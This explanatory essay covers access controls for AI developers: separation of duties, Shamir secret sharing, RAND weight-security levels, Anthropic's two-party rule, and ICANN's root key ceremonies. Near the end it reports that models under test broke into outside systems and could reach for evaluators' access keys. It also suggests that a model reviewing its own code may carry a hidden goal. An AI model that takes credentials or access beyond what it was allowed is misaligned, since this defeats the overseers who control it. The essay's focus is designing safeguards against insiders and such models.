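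According to the official discussion of AC-5, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control aims to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report the request, though two people who have already agreed to cheat can still do so. The discussion also recommends that staff who administer access do not administer audit functions, so that the person who grants access can't erase the record of who used it. It warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an engineer who can't approve her own change in the code library might be able to make the same change directly on the servers.

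Three other practices support this one:

- **Least privilege** gives each account only the powers that its holder's work requires. Someone who adjusts a chatbot's tone needs to edit its instructions but has no need to read its weights.
- **Two-person approval**, which NIST calls dual authorisation, means that the computer carries out an action only after a second person agrees. The second person needs enough time and knowledge to say no. An approver who gets 60 requests a day will soon accept them all, so least privilege also helps by keeping the number of requests low.
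- **Emergency access** lets one person act alone in a crisis. The system alerts other people at once, the access expires after a short time, and someone with a different manager later checks whether the emergency was real.

Reviewing an action afterward is enough only when the developer can reverse it. The developer can restore a safeguard that an engineer wrongly switched off but can't recall published weights, so emergency access should never include the power to publish them.

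### Splitting a key among several people

A two-person rule stops working when either person is ill. A k-of-n rule is more flexible, because any k of the n holders can approve. A company can enforce the rule with software that counts approvals, but whoever administers the software may be able to lower the number required. Cryptography can enforce it more strongly by making the key unusable until k holders cooperate.

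The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method, secret sharing, in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. For a three-of-five rule, a computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each holder one point on it.

If the secret is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 2x + 3x², the holders at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 receive 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can work out the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders cannot, because parabolas through their two points can cross the vertical axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

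Once three holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and they have to trust that it is deleted afterward. Newer methods avoid this by letting each holder produce part of a digital signature, so nobody ever assembles the key.

### Why the holders' principals matter more than their number

If three of five holders must agree to use a key, and each would independently misuse it with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that exactly three would do so is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent. Adding the chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent. This rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 43 compared with a single holder.

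If all five holders have the same boss, who can order them to use the key and has a 2 per cent chance of misusing that power, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 per cent. That is about 18 times the 0.12 per cent risk without a shared boss. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that holders obey their boss, that outside holders have no boss in common, and that each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time.

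| Arrangement | Risk of misuse if no boss interferes | Risk with a boss who misuses power 2 per cent of the time | Approval possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, an employee | 5% | 6.9% | 90% |
| Two of two, both employees | 0.25% | 2.2% | 81% |
| Three of five, all employees | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Five of nine, all employees | 0.003% | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| Three of five, two of them employees | 0.12% | 0.40% | 99.1% |
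| Four of five, three of them employees | 0.003% | 0.20% | 91.9% |

Who credential holders answer to matters more than how many there are. Going from five employees to nine makes a conspiracy among them far less likely but barely changes the total risk, because nearly all of that risk comes from their boss. Replacing three of the five employees with outsiders cuts the total risk by about four-fifths.

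Employees don't always obey. If each of the five had a 20 per cent chance of refusing an improper order, the boss would still get three approvals about 94 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the boss would succeed half the time. A company can make refusal more likely by protecting employees who refuse, but a founder who controls the votes may also be able to withdraw that protection.

Outsiders need limits as well, because in the arrangement with two employees and three outsiders, the outsiders could use the key without the company's consent. If four of the five holders must approve and three of them are employees, neither side can act alone, but approval is possible only about 92 per cent of the time, so the company has to accept more delay.

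If a key is split among five people so that any three can use it together, and each is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, too few will be reachable about 0.9 per cent of the time. That is roughly 75 hours a year, compared with 876 hours for a single holder. This calculation assumes that the holders are unreachable at unrelated times, so it understates the risk if, for example, all five attend the same conference.

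### Security levels for model weights

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company.

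According to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can resist cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 their highest-priority operations. A developer at SL2 might therefore keep out most criminals but fail to stop one of its own engineers from stealing the weights.

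Since then, researchers have mostly worked on the top of the scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scheme from weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It proposes five matching levels and lists 44 ways this knowledge could get out.

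Requiring two people to approve access protects a model's weights much better than it protects ideas. The weights are a very large file on known machines, so a company can enforce this rule for every copy. No approval system can stop an engineer from remembering an idea and sharing it in a short conversation. Limiting who learns an idea protects it better, although this also makes it harder for colleagues to catch each other's mistakes.

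### Anthropic's two-party rule

Anthropic began using its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule for access to the model's weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

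The rule was one of more than 100 new controls. Another limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying it out would take more than two days, during which security staff could notice and block the transfer. The two controls complement each other, since the speed limit still works if both parties to an approval are dishonest.

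Anthropic excluded some people from the threats that ASL-3 is meant to stop, mainly what it calls sophisticated insiders, who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This group includes everyone who would normally use the two-party rule. The rule still hinders them, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop them. It presents the second approval as peer review, so the approver is presumably a colleague with the same employer.

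By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending more for the industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers will probably need controls on all insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". It also recommends roughly SL4 security at that stage. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. That argument is fairly strong for SL4, which is expensive and could slow a company down. It is weaker for controls on a chief executive, because requiring one more signature on rare, dangerous actions takes little effort and gives competitors hardly any advantage.

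Anthropic's process for approving releases has the same gap. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both of whom work for the company, together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on how much risk competitors already create. Anthropic could extend that requirement to other high-risk decisions without creating a new body.

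AI systems hold credentials too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes. If Claude also wrote the change, the author and reviewer may share blind spots or a hidden goal. Copies of one model should therefore count as a single approver, even if they use separate accounts.

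### The internet's root key

Outside key holders have helped protect the domain name system, a central part of the internet, since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into the numbers computers use to find each other, and digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from a single root key, managed by ICANN, a non-profit organisation. Anyone who misused that key could help pass off false answers as genuine.

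ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Staff switch the devices on for formal ceremonies. A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the domain name system, prepares a request covering the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

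Participants in ICANN's root key ceremony need three of seven smart cards to activate a device. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* explains that the cards are kept in deposit boxes inside a safe, and that each box needs two keys. The ceremony administrator has one, and an outside volunteer called a crypto officer has the other. Two more people open the safes, and an external auditor watches. Neither ICANN nor the volunteers can use the root key alone.

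The system has 14 crypto officers, seven for each of two sites, and seven other volunteers who hold shares of a recovery key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI (the ICANN affiliate that runs the system) may serve. The seven officers at each site are listed under seven different countries, so a government that put pressure only on its own nationals would reach only one of the three officers it needed.

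The crypto officers have an easier job than anyone approving an AI model would have. Ceremonies follow a timetable and produce much the same kind of signature each time, so an officer only has to confirm that staff followed the procedure and doesn't have to decide whether the result is safe.

An AI developer could make an outside holder's job nearly as simple. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. A reviewer who approves a model could publish the hashes of its weights, standing instructions and safeguard settings. Before release, the outside holder would check that the hashes still matched and only then use the key. The check takes minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning, so it would not take time from the few expert reviewers. It would also stop anyone from quietly replacing the version that the reviewer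 had tested.

### When a holder should come from outside

Having an outside party hold a credential is most useful when the action it authorizes could harm people outside the company, the developer can't reverse that action, and a few hours' delay would do little damage. Publishing the weights of a powerful model meets all three conditions. Shutting down a model that is attacking another company's computers doesn't, because the developer can restart the model and a delay would let the attack continue.

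| Action | Suggested approval |
|---|---|
| Copy weights between the developer's own machines | Two employees with different managers, with access that expires |
| Publish weights or send them to another organisation | Employees and at least one outside holder |
| Change the standing instructions of a public chatbot | Two employees, with every version sent automatically to an outside archive |
| Release a new version of a high-risk model | Employees and an outside holder who checks the fingerprints |
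| Turn off safeguards for a test | The tester and someone who does not report to the tester's manager |
| Delete or alter logs | Two employees, while an outside body keeps an untouched copy |
| Shut a system down | Any one person on duty |
| Restart it after a safety shutdown | Employees and the reviewer who examined the repair |

The table would be excessive for a small company with a harmless product, where two employees could cover every row.

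A shutdown can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the system. One person's shutdown order could therefore lapse after 24 hours unless a second person confirmed it. This would limit the disruption an angry employee could cause to a day, while still letting one employee stop an attack at once.

The right to replace a key holder is also a privileged credential, as is the right to change the number of approvals required. If a chief executive can dismiss an outside holder at will and appoint a friend, the holder can be removed the first time they disagree. Fixed terms help protect the holder's independence, as does requiring the remaining holders to approve any replacement.

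### Credentials for reviewers

Reviewers need access to do their work, but a careless or dishonest reviewer can do as much damage as an employee. A reviewer's credential should open only the models and records under review, and it should expire by the end of the review. A log should record its use. The credential should normally let the reviewer read records and run models but not change the developer's live system, because a reviewer who has altered a model's instructions can no longer give an independent opinion of them. If the review requires further training, the reviewer can train a separate copy of the model.

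A case at Anthropic's suppliers shows the risk of broad or long-lived keys. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models and were using it for other purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological information. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it.

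A key that worked for only one assigned model and expired every few days would have limited what the contractors could do. Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip, which shows that a log is of little use if nobody reads it. A simple alert for any key used with an unassigned model might have caught the misuse on the first day.

The model under test may also try to use the reviewer's credentials. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic asked evaluators to keep their access keys outside the isolated environment where the model runs. The model can then receive requests and send answers but can't read the keys.

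If the developer can see a log of every file reviewers open, it can tell which suspicion they are pursuing and prepare an explanation, or work out which employee talked to them. An independent party could keep the detailed log instead and give it to the developer only if there were signs of a leak. The developer would still see how much data left its systems, which is what it most needs to know to prevent theft.

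### Emergencies and extra targets

Shared control can slow the response to an emergency. If each of five holders is reachable 90 per cent of the time, at least three will be available about 99 per cent of the time. But at three on a Sunday morning, each might be reachable only 50 per cent of the time, and three would then be available only half the time. An on-call rota or holders in several time zones would help, at some expense.

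One person on duty can handle many emergencies, because they only require stopping something. Anthropic, for example, responded to the contractors by withdrawing access. Emergencies are harder to handle when stopping is itself harmful and the system needs a repair. One engineer on duty could then have emergency access to restore the last version that passed review. Anything new would still need approval, because a change written in a hurry at night is more likely than most to contain a mistake.

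The second objection is that every additional holder gives criminals and foreign governments another person to bribe, threaten or deceive. This is correct if the company adds holders without raising the threshold. If three holders are still enough, increasing the number of holders from five to ten raises the chance of misuse from about 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. Requiring six of the ten would lower it to about 0.0003 per cent, but six people are harder to gather than three.

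Outside holders may also be easier targets than employees, since they work part-time and may not have a security team. The developer can limit the harm from a compromised holder by giving each one as little access as possible. Someone who only compares fingerprints and holds one share of a key never needs to see the weights, the training data or the plans for the next model. A criminal who bribed that person would gain one of the several approvals required, but none of that information.
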